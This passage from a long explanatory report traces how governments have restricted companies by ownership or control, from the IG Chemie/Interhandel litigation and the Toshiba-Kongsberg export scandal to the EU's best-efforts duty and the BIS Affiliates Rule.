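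The House of Lords reversed this. The judges agreed that the secretary had no authority to start the lawsuit. A majority also accepted Lord Parker's test, under which an English company could become an enemy if the people who actually controlled it lived in enemy territory or took orders from enemies. A court therefore had to look at how the company was run. Having German shareholders was not enough to make a company an enemy, but it was evidence of who might be giving the orders.

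American judges kept to the older rule for another generation. In February 1918 American officials seized the Philippine assets of Behn, Meyer & Co., a company formed in a British colony but mostly owned by Germans. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1925 that the company could sue to get its property back, because the Trading with the Enemy Act defined an enemy company by where it was formed and where it did business. If that rule had still applied in 1942, IG Chemie could probably have recovered its GAF shares by proving that it was formed in Switzerland and did no business in enemy territory.

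Congress changed the law in December 1941 to let the president seize the property of any foreign country or its nationals. Hiding enemy ownership behind a neutral company no longer protected property from seizure, but the government could now also seize the property of companies from friendly countries. In *Clark v. Uebersee Finanz-Korporation* (1947), the government argued that a Swiss company could not sue for its property because it was foreign. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Douglas wrote in its opinion that Congress had widened the power to reach enemy interests behind "innocent fronts", so a company free of enemy interests could still get its property back. He also wrote that the 1925 definition of an enemy no longer fitted the amended law.

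This ruling decided only whether the case could go ahead, so the court had assumed that everything Uebersee said about itself was true. The trial showed that the real power over the company lay with Wilhelm von Opel, a German whose family had sold its car business to General Motors. He had given his son Fritz property that was then used to acquire Uebersee, but had kept the right to use that property and most of its income. In *Uebersee Finanz-Korp. v. McGrath* (1952) the Supreme Court held that the son had legal title but deferred completely to his father, and that this was enough to give the company an "enemy taint". The government did not have to prove that anyone had used Uebersee against the United States, because the power to do so was sufficient.

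On the same day, in *Kaufman v. Societe Internationale* (1952), the court dealt with IG Chemie itself. Some American shareholders accepted the government's charge that enemies dominated the company, but argued that they should not lose their own stakes. The majority agreed, and held that although enemy control could justify seizing all the assets, the government must protect an innocent shareholder's proportionate interest in them.

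The three dissenting justices thought a company should answer for its conduct with all its assets, as it would in an antitrust case, and warned that it would be hard to disprove a shareholder's account of his own loyalties. They also pointed to a separate provision that barred officials from returning property to a foreign company if enemies had controlled it or owned 50 percent or more of its stock. That test is much easier to apply, and BIS's suspended rule on companies owned by listed parties uses the same percentage.

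### The Proclaimed List

The US government could seize only property inside the United States. To reach German-linked firms in Latin America, President Roosevelt authorised the Proclaimed List on 17 July 1941, nearly five months before the country entered the war. The Ford dealers in Spain who turned away Robert Schmidt's parts were afraid of this list.

The secretary of state chose the names with the Treasury, Justice and Commerce departments, the export control administrator and the office that handled commercial relations with Latin America. In practice they worked through an interdepartmental committee, which relied on reports from American embassies and consulates, on the British blacklist and on intelligence agents. A firm could be listed for its owners, its suppliers, or its reputation for helping the Axis, and officials did not have to notify it or hold a hearing first.

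The first edition had about 1,800 names, all in Latin America. The list grew to around 15,000 as the government added firms in neutral Europe and elsewhere. A listed firm could not buy American goods, and Americans had to treat it as if it were German or Italian. Many local companies also stopped dealing with listed firms, for fear of being listed themselves.

A firm could petition to get off the list through an American embassy or consulate. It usually had to show that it had changed, for example by dropping German suppliers, dismissing employees or selling to an acceptable owner. This gave American diplomats influence over who owned and ran businesses in neutral countries. The United States withdrew the list in July 1946.

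Some of the listings were clearly mistakes. Max Paul Friedman's *Nazis and Good Neighbors* (2003) describes a wider American campaign against Germans in Latin America that relied partly on rumour and denunciation, and whose targets included Jewish refugees and opponents of Hitler. A trader could also gain from reporting a competitor. There seems to be no reliable count of how many listed firms were innocent, and one would be hard to produce because officials never had to prove their case against anyone.

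### Safehaven and the files in Basel

By 1944 the American government worried that Germans would move money, patents and companies into neutral countries and use these assets to rebuild German power after the war. That year the Foreign Economic Administration, a wartime agency, started the Safehaven programme with the State and Treasury departments. Embassy staff and intelligence officers traced German holdings in Switzerland, Sweden, Spain, Portugal and other neutral countries, and diplomats pressed those governments to freeze them.

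Switzerland froze German assets on 16 February 1945. In the Washington Accord of May 1946, it agreed to sell them and give the Allies half the proceeds, and to pay 250 million francs in gold. The sales dragged on, and in 1952 Switzerland settled the Allies' share of the proceeds with a single payment of 121.5 million francs.

The IG Chemie case showed a weakness in the programme, because American investigators needed Swiss cooperation to examine the company's records. In November 1945 Swiss officials refused to let American officers see the files, saying that the German interest "cannot be proved", though any proof was most likely in those files. American lawyers went to Zurich in July 1946 believing that the Swiss had agreed to a joint investigation, but the Swiss refused to proceed with it. Both sides had an interest in the answer, because the United States would keep a valuable company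 if IG Chemie was German, and Switzerland would keep it otherwise.

In January 1948 a Swiss review body lifted the block on the company, by then renamed Interhandel, and the Swiss government asked Washington to return the GAF shares. The State Department refused in July, saying that the accord covered only German property in Switzerland and that the Swiss decision had no effect on shares the United States had seized at home.

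### Bank records, settlement and sale

Interhandel sued in Washington in October 1948, and the case soon came to depend on the Basel bank's records. The trial judge ordered Interhandel to produce them, but the Swiss authorities forbade it because handing them over would have broken Swiss criminal law. Interhandel produced more than 190,000 documents but could not fully comply with the order, and the judge dismissed its claim.

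In *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958) the Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of Interhandel's case. It accepted that the judge could order a party to produce records protected by foreign law, but held that dismissal was too harsh because Interhandel had tried in good faith to comply. The trial judge could still draw conclusions against the company from the missing records. The ruling concerned evidence and left open whether IG Chemie had been German, though it is sometimes grouped with the Uebersee cases.

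Switzerland had meanwhile taken the dispute to the International Court of Justice in October 1957. By then, Time reported, GAF had assets of $163 million and annual sales of $133 million. The commentary *Interhandel* explains that the court declined to hear the claim in March 1959, by nine votes to six, because Interhandel had not yet exhausted its remedies in American courts.

The law required the government to keep disputed property until the lawsuit ended, so the Justice Department ran a large chemical business for two decades. Congress relaxed this rule in 1962. The two sides announced a compromise in 1963 and formally settled the case in 1964. *Settlement of the Interhandel Case* (1965) notes that the agreement left out the 11 percent of GAF's shares that Interhandel had never claimed.

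In March 1965 the attorney general sold the government's common stock for over $329 million, according to the U.S. Court of Claims in *J. Robert Bonnar et al. v. the United States* (1971). Interhandel received roughly $120 million of this. Because the parties settled, no American court decided whether the break of 1940 was genuine. The large payment to a company that the government had spent over twenty years calling a front suggests that the Justice Department was not certain of winning at trial, though the rights of innocent shareholders would have forced it to give up part of the money anyway.

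### Standard Oil, a partner

Standard Oil of New Jersey, then the largest American oil company, was IG Farben's partner but never its subsidiary. In 1929 the companies agreed, broadly, that Standard would get the rights outside Germany to IG Farben's process for making oil from coal, and that each would stay out of the other's main business. In 1930 they set up a jointly owned company, Jasco, to develop processes that fell between the two businesses, including ones for making synthetic rubber.

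IG Chemie was also part of this deal. In its tax claim against IG Chemie, the Justice Department said the company gave Standard copies of a "Four Party Agreement" and the shares of a small company in November 1929, and received a company worth about $35 million in return. The department valued the untaxed gain at nearly $33 million and demanded about $9.5 million in tax, penalties and interest.

In September 1939, after war broke out in Europe, representatives of Standard and IG Farben met in The Hague. IG Farben signed over patents and its share of Jasco, and the two sides discussed how to carry on if the United States entered the war. Standard later described the transfer as a way to get valuable technology into American hands. The government suspected that Standard was holding the property until IG Farben could reclaim it. When the Custodian seized these assets, Standard sued, and the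 courts eventually returned some and let the government keep the rest.

The control test was little use against Standard, which was American-owned and American-run. The Justice Department instead used antitrust law, which required proof of an agreement that restrained trade, not proof of disloyalty. On 25 March 1942 Standard and its co-defendants pleaded no contest, paid fines totalling $50,000, and accepted a consent decree, a court order the parties agree to without a trial. The decree opened the patents covered by the IG Farben agreements to other American companies, royalty-free during the war.

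Thurman Arnold, head of the department's antitrust division, told a Senate committee the next day that the arrangement had held back American production of synthetic rubber. Standard answered that it had learned more from IG Farben than it had given away. Because of the no-contest plea, no court decided between the two accounts. The fine was trivial for a company of Standard's size, but the government got the patents. It needed them more urgently than a verdict because Japan had by then captured most of the world's natural rubber supply.

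## Foreign subsidiaries caught between two governments, 1965 to 1987

In 1942 the US Treasury gave orders to American-owned companies in Latin America but not in occupied France, where it had no way to enforce them. After China entered the Korean War in 1950, the Treasury banned trade with China, and this time the ban covered any company that Americans owned or controlled, wherever it was incorporated. An American-owned factory near Paris could therefore break American law by filling an order that was legal in France. The French government did not accept this, and the subsidiaries had to choose which government to disobey.

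### Trailers for China

In December 1964 Fruehauf-France, a maker of truck trailers, agreed to sell 60 of them for about 1.8 million francs to Berliet, a French truck company that planned to export them to China. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, both companies were French, but American shareholders affiliated with the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of Fruehauf-France. In January 1965 the U.S. Treasury ordered the American side to stop the sale.

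The parent company in Detroit had to obey, because the Treasury could prosecute its executives. But Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract and threatened to claim over 5 million francs in damages, almost three times the price of the trailers. Berliet also accounted for about 40 percent of Fruehauf-France's exports. Americans held five of the eight seats on the board, so the French directors, including Massardy, could not outvote them and went to court instead. In February a French commercial court put a temporary administrator in charge of the company for three months, and he carried out the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment in May.

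The appeal court relied on French company law and did not rule that the Treasury's order broke international law. It held that a judge should put the company's interests above the personal interests of some shareholders, even if they are the majority. Cancelling the contract would have ruined Fruehauf-France's finances and reputation and put more than 600 people out of work.

The American directors were going to break a signed contract at a cost that might have destroyed the company, for a reason unrelated to its business. That went further than turning down business, which majority shareholders are arguably entitled to do, or giving up a profitable sale for the good of the group, which parents often tell subsidiaries to do.

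The Treasury did not punish anyone. It accepted that the Americans no longer controlled Fruehauf-France once the administrator took over, much as Ford had lost control of Ford-Werke to a German custodian. The result was also good for the parent company in Detroit, which had obeyed its own government and kept a solvent subsidiary.

### The Siberian pipeline

The next dispute involved far more money. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan restricted exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American designs under licence. Many of these companies had already signed contracts.

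The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president control exports by anyone subject to American jurisdiction, and the Commerce Department read this to include foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. The department had a separate argument for applying the controls to licensees, many of whom had promised in their licence agreements to follow American export rules.

The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, replied that a company has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office. It relied on a 1970 judgment of the International Court of Justice and argued that neither American shareholders nor American technology made a European company American. Europeans also complained that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration answered that the Soviet Union spent foreign currency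 on grain but would earn it from gas.

Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, had agreed to build 21 compressors, which push gas along a pipeline. Three were ready to ship from Le Havre in August 1982 when Dresser Industries told its subsidiary to stop. On 23 August the French government ordered Dresser France to deliver them, under a 1959 law on requisitioning goods and services. The compressors left by ship three days later. The US Commerce Department responded the same day by barring Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology.

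The managers of Dresser France could say they had no choice, since they would have faced prosecution in France for refusing. This did not protect them the way the administrator had protected Fruehauf-France. The requisition took one decision away from the parent company in Dallas but left it in control of the subsidiary, so the US government could still treat Dresser France as American-controlled. The penalty hurt Dresser France because it depended on its parent's designs. According to accounts from the time, the subsidiary also lost its connection to a technical database on a computer in Pittsburgh.

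Dresser sued in Washington, but a federal judge refused to block the penalty in advance. Reagan lifted the pipeline restrictions in November 1982, so American courts never ruled on whether he could impose them on foreign subsidiaries.

A Dutch court did rule on that question. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V.*, a French company ordered 2,400 strings of geophones from Sensor, a Dutch company, in an order that named the Soviet Union as the destination. Prospectors use geophones, which detect ground vibrations, to look for oil. Sensor's ultimate parent company was in Texas, and after June 1982 Sensor said the American embargo prevented it from delivering.

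The French buyer asked the District Court in The Hague for an urgent order. The judge found that Dutch law governed the contract, so the American ban could excuse Sensor only if a Dutch court ought to give effect to it. He thought a court should not do so if the ban exceeded what international law allowed. *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (2021), the published report of the ruling of 17 September 1982, lists the principles he considered.

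Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals abroad, but Sensor was Dutch. It was formed under Dutch law and had its seat in the Netherlands, and a 1956 treaty between the Netherlands and the United States defined a company's nationality in the same way. The protective principle lets a state act against conduct abroad that threatens its security or basic functions, such as forging its currency, but the judge did not think a foreign policy goal qualified. The effects doctrine lets a state act against conduct abroad that does direct harm at home. The judge found no such harm to the United States from a Dutch company's sale to the Soviet Union, and he ordered Sensor to deliver.

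*Sensor* was a single judge's decision in urgent proceedings, and it did not bind courts elsewhere. It also concerned a claim based on who owned the seller. Today's chip controls rely mostly on the origin of goods, so the case is only indirect authority against them. It might have more weight against a US claim to control chips that a foreign factory made with American tools, because Washington made a similar claim over European licensees of American companies in 1982.

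### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute is broader than a requisition order, which applies to one company and one delivery. It forbids companies in a country to obey certain foreign sanctions or export controls. Britain passed one in 1980, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, and used it during the pipeline dispute to forbid four companies, including John Brown, which made turbines for the pipeline, to comply with the American embargo.

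The European Union's version dates from 1996, and its annex lists the foreign laws it opposes, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Companies incorporated in the Union, including American-owned subsidiaries, must not comply with the listed laws and must tell the European Commission if these laws affect their interests. European courts must not enforce foreign judgments based on the listed laws. A company that loses money because someone else applied these laws can sue for damages, and a company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying them can ask the Commission for permission to comply.

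Blocking laws are meant to give a company a good legal excuse for ignoring Washington, and to make Washington face a conflict with an ally if it penalizes the company. They often fail because a large company usually has more to lose in the American market than in fines at home. After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, the European Union added the restored American sanctions to the list covered by its blocking law, but most large European companies left Iran anyway.

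It is also hard to prove why a company dropped a customer. In 2021 the Union's highest court ruled on a case in which Telekom Deutschland, a telephone company, had cancelled an Iranian bank's contracts. The court said that a company can normally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying listed American sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason.

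The EAR are not on the Union's list, so a European data centre does not break the Union's blocking rules by turning away a Chinese customer because of American chip controls. China adopted blocking rules of its own in 2021. A government can instead let companies obey other countries' unilateral export controls without enforcing those controls itself, as Singapore does.

### Milling machines for Leningrad

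In the Toshiba case, Washington could not claim jurisdiction through ownership or origin, because the sellers were Japanese and Norwegian and no American goods or technology were involved. But the sale did break rules the allies had agreed on in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which began work in Paris in 1950.

COCOM kept common lists of goods that its members would not sell to communist countries without unanimous consent. It rested on an informal understanding, not a treaty. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, explains that each government enforced the lists through its own law and that COCOM had no penalties for members that failed to do so. COCOM had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of around $500,000.

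In 1979 a Soviet trade organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, to find machines for cutting ship propellers. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, which was 50.8 percent owned by the electronics company Toshiba Corporation. According to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), the parties agreed on four machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could cut propellers up to 11 metres across. The machines could cut very complex curves because they moved along nine axes at once, while COCOM's export rules allowed only two.

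The Soviet buyers wanted Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, to supply the computers that guided the machines. Kongsberg signed a contract worth about $2 million in April 1981. Japanese export officials were already scrutinizing Wako Koeki because it traded with Vietnam, so C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the exports.

Toshiba Machine had turned down a similar Soviet request in the mid-1970s, and a French company, Ratier-Forest, apparently took the order instead. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* summarises a New York law firm's investigation, which found that when the Soviets came back, Toshiba Machine's president told his export sales manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". When Soviet engineers visited the factory, staff showed them only the machines' simple functions during working hours and demonstrated the rest after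 everyone else had gone home.

The licence papers were false in both countries. In May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to export a two-axis machine, the TDP 70/110, for a civilian electricity project in Leningrad. According to Wrubel, the model did not appear in Toshiba's sales brochures, but no inspector asked about it. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that it was selling a two-axis controller.

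Officials in both countries generally checked the paperwork but did not inspect the goods. The National Academies describe Japan's system as based largely on trust that companies would file truthful applications. MITI may also have helped companies evade export controls, since Japanese newspapers reported a memo in which an official advised Toshiba on ways around the COCOM rules.

The machines reached Leningrad's Baltic shipyard in 1983 and early 1984. Toshiba Machine also sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Engineers from Japan and Norway travelled to Leningrad several times to install the equipment, apparently without Western intelligence agencies noticing.

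### The insider's letter

The case came to light through Kumagai, who had run Wako Koeki's Moscow office. After the company dismissed him, he allegedly threatened to reveal the sale unless someone paid him. Nobody paid him, and in December 1985 he wrote to COCOM with what he knew.

Pentagon officials gave a different account, saying they had worked out the sale from a series of clues. In one version, mentioned by King's College London, the Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. The accounts are compatible, and the Pentagon may well have had suspicions before the letter. But the letter named the companies, and none of the Pentagon's reported clues seems to have led to an official inquiry before it arrived.

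MITI's first inquiry failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story, while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. At a COCOM meeting in January 1987, the American government told Norway about Kongsberg's part, and as far as Wicken could tell, the Norwegians took the news calmly. The allegations reached the press that spring, and in May Japanese police raided Toshiba Machine's offices.

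Japan had a three-year limit on prosecuting export offences, and the first machines had shipped in 1983 and the first half of 1984. In early 1986 prosecutors could probably still have brought charges over most of them, but because of the delay, the limit had expired by the time they made arrests.

### Penalties in Japan, Norway and the United States

Prosecutors therefore charged Toshiba Machine only with supplying parts and software after the sale. In 1988 the Tokyo District Court fined it 2 million yen, about $15,700, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The court gave two executives suspended sentences of ten months and a year.

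Japan's administrative penalty was much heavier. MITI barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, though it later lifted the ban for China. King's College London puts the cost at over $100 million. MITI also stopped C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned in apology. Japan then raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five, extended the time limit for prosecution and planned to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80.

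Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading subsidiary and charged its manager with giving false information to licensing officials. It also reviewed every export licence Kongsberg had received since 1970. Norwegian police found that the Toshiba deal was far from unique. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*, French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years.

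American law did not cover the sale, so Congress threatened the companies' access to the American market and government contracts, which Washington did control. Members of the House smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. In June 1987 the Senate rejected a permanent ban on Toshiba and Kongsberg products by 78 votes to 19, but approved an amendment by Senator Jake Garn to ban imports from the two companies for two to five years.

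The amendment covered the parent companies too. Its supporters wanted to make foreign companies afraid to sell sensitive equipment, and a tiny fine in Tokyo was unlikely to do that. The Reagan administration opposed it, arguing that other countries might retaliate and that COCOM's members would cooperate less if one of them punished the others' companies. American companies that bought from Toshiba also lobbied against it. Toshiba was, for example, Apple's only supplier of a printer for its publishing system.

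Wrubel thought the United States should leave punishment to Japan and Norway unless their penalties proved weaker than American ones, and in that case should punish only those responsible. She noted that American law generally doesn't hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary's conduct it knew nothing about.

Most of the evidence on what Toshiba Corporation knew comes from an inquiry it paid for. Donald Zoeller, the American lawyer who led the inquiry, told The Christian Science Monitor that the sales had approval "at the highest level" of Toshiba Machine, but the inquiry cleared the parent company. Toshiba said it knew of no illegal sale until after the May raid. The press had already reported the allegations by then, so Toshiba must at least have believed its subsidiary's denials.

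Congress compromised in the trade act of 1988. According to TIMEWELL's *Export control violation case studies*, the order implementing it banned imports of Toshiba Machine's products for three years. Toshiba Corporation lost only its American government contracts for the same period, and kept a consumer market worth billions of dollars a year.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

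A submarine's propeller makes noise when its blades cause pressure changes in the water and when they pass through the hull's wake. Machining the blades more precisely can reduce both kinds of noise. The Soviet navy had a strong reason to want quieter propellers, because John Walker, an American who spied for the Soviet Union, had revealed how well the United States could track Soviet submarines.

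One Pentagon official estimated that the sale had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion to catch up. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but could now hear them only from ten. A contributor to *Toshiba Sales and the Soviets*, in the Los Angeles Times, accepted that other parts of a submarine make noise, but called the machines vital to quieting them.

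The main objection is that the Soviet Union already had quieter submarines entering service in the late 1970s, before Toshiba Machine delivered anything. American officials contradicted each other over whether the propellers had improved before or after the sale. The Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba* reports the company's argument that the Soviets already had the technology from France. It replies that Toshiba itself had sold such machines as early as 1974, which contradicts the company's own inquiry.

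The sale probably helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The Soviet buyers spent years trying to get nine-axis machines, and a shipyard can fit better propellers to submarines it has already built. But the machines' effect is very hard to separate from that of the French machines, quieter engines and the Soviet Union's own research. King's College London found damage estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew the true figure. The Pentagon had a reason to overstate the damage because it wanted money for anti-submarine research, while Toshiba had a reason to understate it because it wanted to avoid sanctions.

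### Europe's duty on parent companies

Toshiba Corporation said in its defence that it did not know what its subsidiary was doing. Since June 2024, European parent companies have been expected to find out what their subsidiaries outside the European Union are doing. Baker McKenzie's *EU Commission issues new guidance on best efforts obligations* (2025) explains that Article 8a of the Union's main Russia sanctions regulation requires parents to use "best efforts" to ensure that their foreign subsidiaries do not undermine the sanctions. The Belarus sanctions contain a matching duty.

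The Union does not claim that its sanctions bind these subsidiaries. If a German company's subsidiary in Turkey sells Russia a machine that no one in the Union may export there, the subsidiary has not broken European law, but its German parent may be liable if it did too little to stop the sale. Zeitlinger, Lansky and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sanctions 2026* that a foreign subsidiary generally can't circumvent rules that don't apply to it, so the Union defined the parent's duty in terms of "undermining" the sanctions, which means causing an effect that they are meant to prevent.

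Squire Patton Boggs' *Key Updates on the Best Efforts Obligation Under Article 8a* describes a duty to take steps that are reasonable and proportionate to the company's size, such as internal controls and risk management. A parent that has lost control of a subsidiary through no fault of its own, for example because of the law in the subsidiary's country, is not expected to do the impossible. That might cover a case like Nexperia's, where a Chinese unit stopped obeying its Dutch head office.

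The Union therefore tells American-owned subsidiaries in Europe to ignore some American sanctions, while asking European parents to use their influence over subsidiaries elsewhere. Critics can reasonably call this inconsistent, since the Treasury also worked through the parent when it tried to stop the sale of Fruehauf's trailers. The main difference is that the Treasury wanted the sale stopped, whereas Article 8a requires an effort and makes allowance for foreign law. A European parent in the position of Fruehauf's American parent would probably have had to object to the sale, but would have had a good defence once a court took control of its subsidiary.

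The duty still falls on the parents alone. The Commission explained it in November 2024 and again in August 2025, but there seems to be no court ruling yet on how much effort is enough. The Union can also sanction foreign companies directly, whether or not they have a European parent. Its sanctions package of 23 July 2026 froze the assets of three companies in the United Arab Emirates, one in Singapore and one in China, according to Mondaq's *EU Council Adopts 21st Sanctions Package Against Russia*.

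## The Affiliates Rule and Nexperia: restricting companies by who owns them

Europe's best-efforts duty makes a parent company answer for what its foreign subsidiary sells. In September 2025 the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule to address a different problem, subsidiaries buying what their parents cannot. The BIS rule required sellers to treat a foreign company as if it were on the Entity List when listed companies owned at least half of it. It was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it as part of a trade truce with China, and it is due to return in January 2027.

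The rule immediately affected Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner was on the list. The Dutch government intervened in the company a day after the rule took effect, and China then stopped Nexperia's Chinese factory from exporting. A year later the Dutch and Chinese halves of the company were fighting each other in court.

### The "legally distinct" standard

Before the rule, BIS applied an Entity List entry to the named company and to anything in the same country that was legally part of it. That included branches, even those that traded under another name, but not subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* cites BIS's old advice that subsidiaries and other affiliates were not "per se" restricted.

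Suppose BIS had listed a chipmaker in Shanghai and required a licence for everything subject to the EAR. An American firm could still generally sell a spare pump without a licence to a Penang trading company wholly owned by the chipmaker, unless the firm knew the pump was going on to Shanghai. Almost all entries also covered a company only in the country where it was listed. A listed Chinese company's own sales office in Malaysia was therefore not restricted, unless BIS had listed the office too or the seller had information that the goods were for the Chinese company.

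BIS often closed these gaps by listing affiliates by name. But each listing takes a majority vote of an interagency committee and then a published rule, while a listed company can set up a new subsidiary in days. In *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the text of the Affiliates Rule, BIS complained of the time this took and said that listed companies could use new firms to deceive sellers.

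### Counting to 50 percent

The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. It covers any foreign company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, directly or through other companies, alone or together. Listed parties include companies on the Entity List or a separate list of military end users, and people and firms under certain Treasury sanctions.

Davis Polk's *BIS adopts 50% rule* (2025) gives an example in which a company on the Entity List owns 30 percent of a firm and a company on the military list owns 20 percent. The total is 50 percent, so the rule covers the firm, even if the two owners have never cooperated or the other shareholders can block them.

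The rule applies at each link in a chain of ownership, without multiplying the percentages. Suppose listed company A owns 50 percent of B, and B owns 50 percent of C. B takes on A's restrictions in full because A owns half of it, and C takes them on because B owns half of C, even though A's economic interest in C is only 25 percent. If C owned 50 percent of a fourth company, the rule would cover that company too, although A's interest in it would be only 12.5 percent.

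The same method can also leave a company unrestricted. Suppose A owns 49 percent of B, B owns 60 percent of C, and A owns the other 40 percent of C directly. A's economic interest in C is 0.49 × 60 + 40, or about 69 percent. But A owns less than 50 percent of B, so B's stake in C doesn't count, and A's direct 40 percent is not enough to meet the threshold. Davis Polk takes this example from Treasury guidance on sanctions. BIS hasn't repeated it, but said it was adopting the Treasury's rule, so the result is probably the same.

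A listed company might own 49 percent of a data-centre operator in Singapore and have a contract that lets it appoint four of the seven directors. It would run the business in practice, but the rule wouldn't cover the operator. According to BIS's published answers to exporters' questions, as paraphrased in Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), control without 50 percent ownership is only a warning sign. The seller should look into the operator more carefully, and can go ahead if no other rule requires a licence and it is satisfied that the goods aren't really for the listed owner.

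The rule also extends restrictions only from owners to the companies they own. If BIS lists a subsidiary, its parent and the parent's other subsidiaries can still buy unless the entry also covers them.

### When the owners face different restrictions

Each Entity List entry has its own terms, so a company with several listed owners gets the strictest terms that apply to any of them. In BIS's example, company A owns 35 percent of company C, and company B owns 15 percent. Selling to A requires a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Selling to B requires a licence only for goods on the control list, with case-by-case review. Anyone selling to C has to follow A's terms, and would have to even if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35 percent.

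This matters for chips because some entries, such as Huawei's, have a footnote that triggers the foreign direct product rule, and the Affiliates Rule extends that footnote to subsidiaries. A Taiwanese factory might therefore need an American licence to supply a joint venture half-owned by Huawei, even if BIS had never named the venture.

The Affiliates Rule adds less for the most advanced AI chips, because BIS already requires a licence when the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. It mainly affects other items a listed group might want, such as spare parts for chipmaking machines, design software and ordinary servers.

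### Red Flag 29 and strict liability

The Affiliates Rule added Red Flag 29 to BIS's list of red flags, which are signs that a sale may be going to a forbidden user. If a seller knows that a foreign customer has a listed owner, the seller must find out how much that owner holds. If the seller can't, it needs a licence for any sale that would require one if made to the owner, unless an exception applies. In effect, sellers have to treat an unknown stake as if it were at least half, because otherwise a listed company could free its subsidiary from the restrictions by keeping the share register secret.

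The application must name the listed owner and explain how the seller tried to find the size of the owner's stake and why it could not. If BIS determines that the stake is below half, it returns the application with a note that no licence is necessary, which is in effect an official ruling. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, doubted that this would help many exporters, because BIS already had a very long backlog of applications.

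A seller can break the rule without knowing that its customer has a listed owner, because the Entity List imposes strict liability. For example, a German distributor might sell American network equipment to a company in Dubai after tracing its ownership only as far as a Cypriot holding company. If a listed firm owns 60 percent of that holding company, the distributor has broken the rule. BIS would consider the distributor's ignorance only when setting the penalty. The wartime Trading with the Enemy Act was more lenient about honest ignorance.

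Sellers were already strictly liable for sales to listed companies, but they could protect themselves fairly well by checking names against the government's Consolidated Screening List. BIS admitted that this list would no longer be complete. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* points out that BIS did not explain how much research it expects when nothing suggests a listed owner. BIS also did not explain how it would decide an application if its own staff could not determine the ownership percentage.

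### Why BIS tested ownership and not control

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has for years used a 50 percent test that is also based on ownership, not control. BIS argued that exporters already had software and procedures for the Treasury's test, so using the same one would cost them less than learning a new one.

A percentage is also much easier to check than control. The American government had subpoenas and a staff of lawyers, and it still spent two decades arguing over who really controlled General Aniline and Film. A distributor has neither, and under strict liability it would be responsible for any secret agreement it failed to discover. A control test would therefore probably need a knowledge requirement, which would make the rule harder to enforce.

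Owners can, however, arrange their shareholdings to fall below the threshold. A listed company with 51 percent of a subsidiary can sell 2 percent to a friend and keep running the business. Kharon, which sells ownership data to exporters, found that a listed individual named Avery had transferred several of his companies to relatives and associates before and after his listing, one of them shortly after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule. Such transfers may be genuine, and corporate records alone can't show who still controls the companies.

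BIS can also list a company below the threshold by name, and a general prohibition in the EAR bars sales to any firm that the seller has reason to know is a front. BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. If it were 25 percent, owners would still have a reason to stop at 24, though they would usually find it harder to run the company with that stake.

The test can also be too broad. It covers a joint venture half-owned by a listed company even if that owner is passive and the venture never passes anything on to it. The venture can ask BIS to exclude it. However, the committee needs only a majority vote to add a name but a unanimous vote to change an entry, so one department can keep an innocent company under restrictions.

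### A truce over rare earths

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, China announced new export restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets, which manufacturers need for electric motors, electronics and weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month. According to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, the talks led China to suspend the October restrictions. China also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. In return, BIS (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, until 9 November 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called this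 one of the Trump administration's key concessions.

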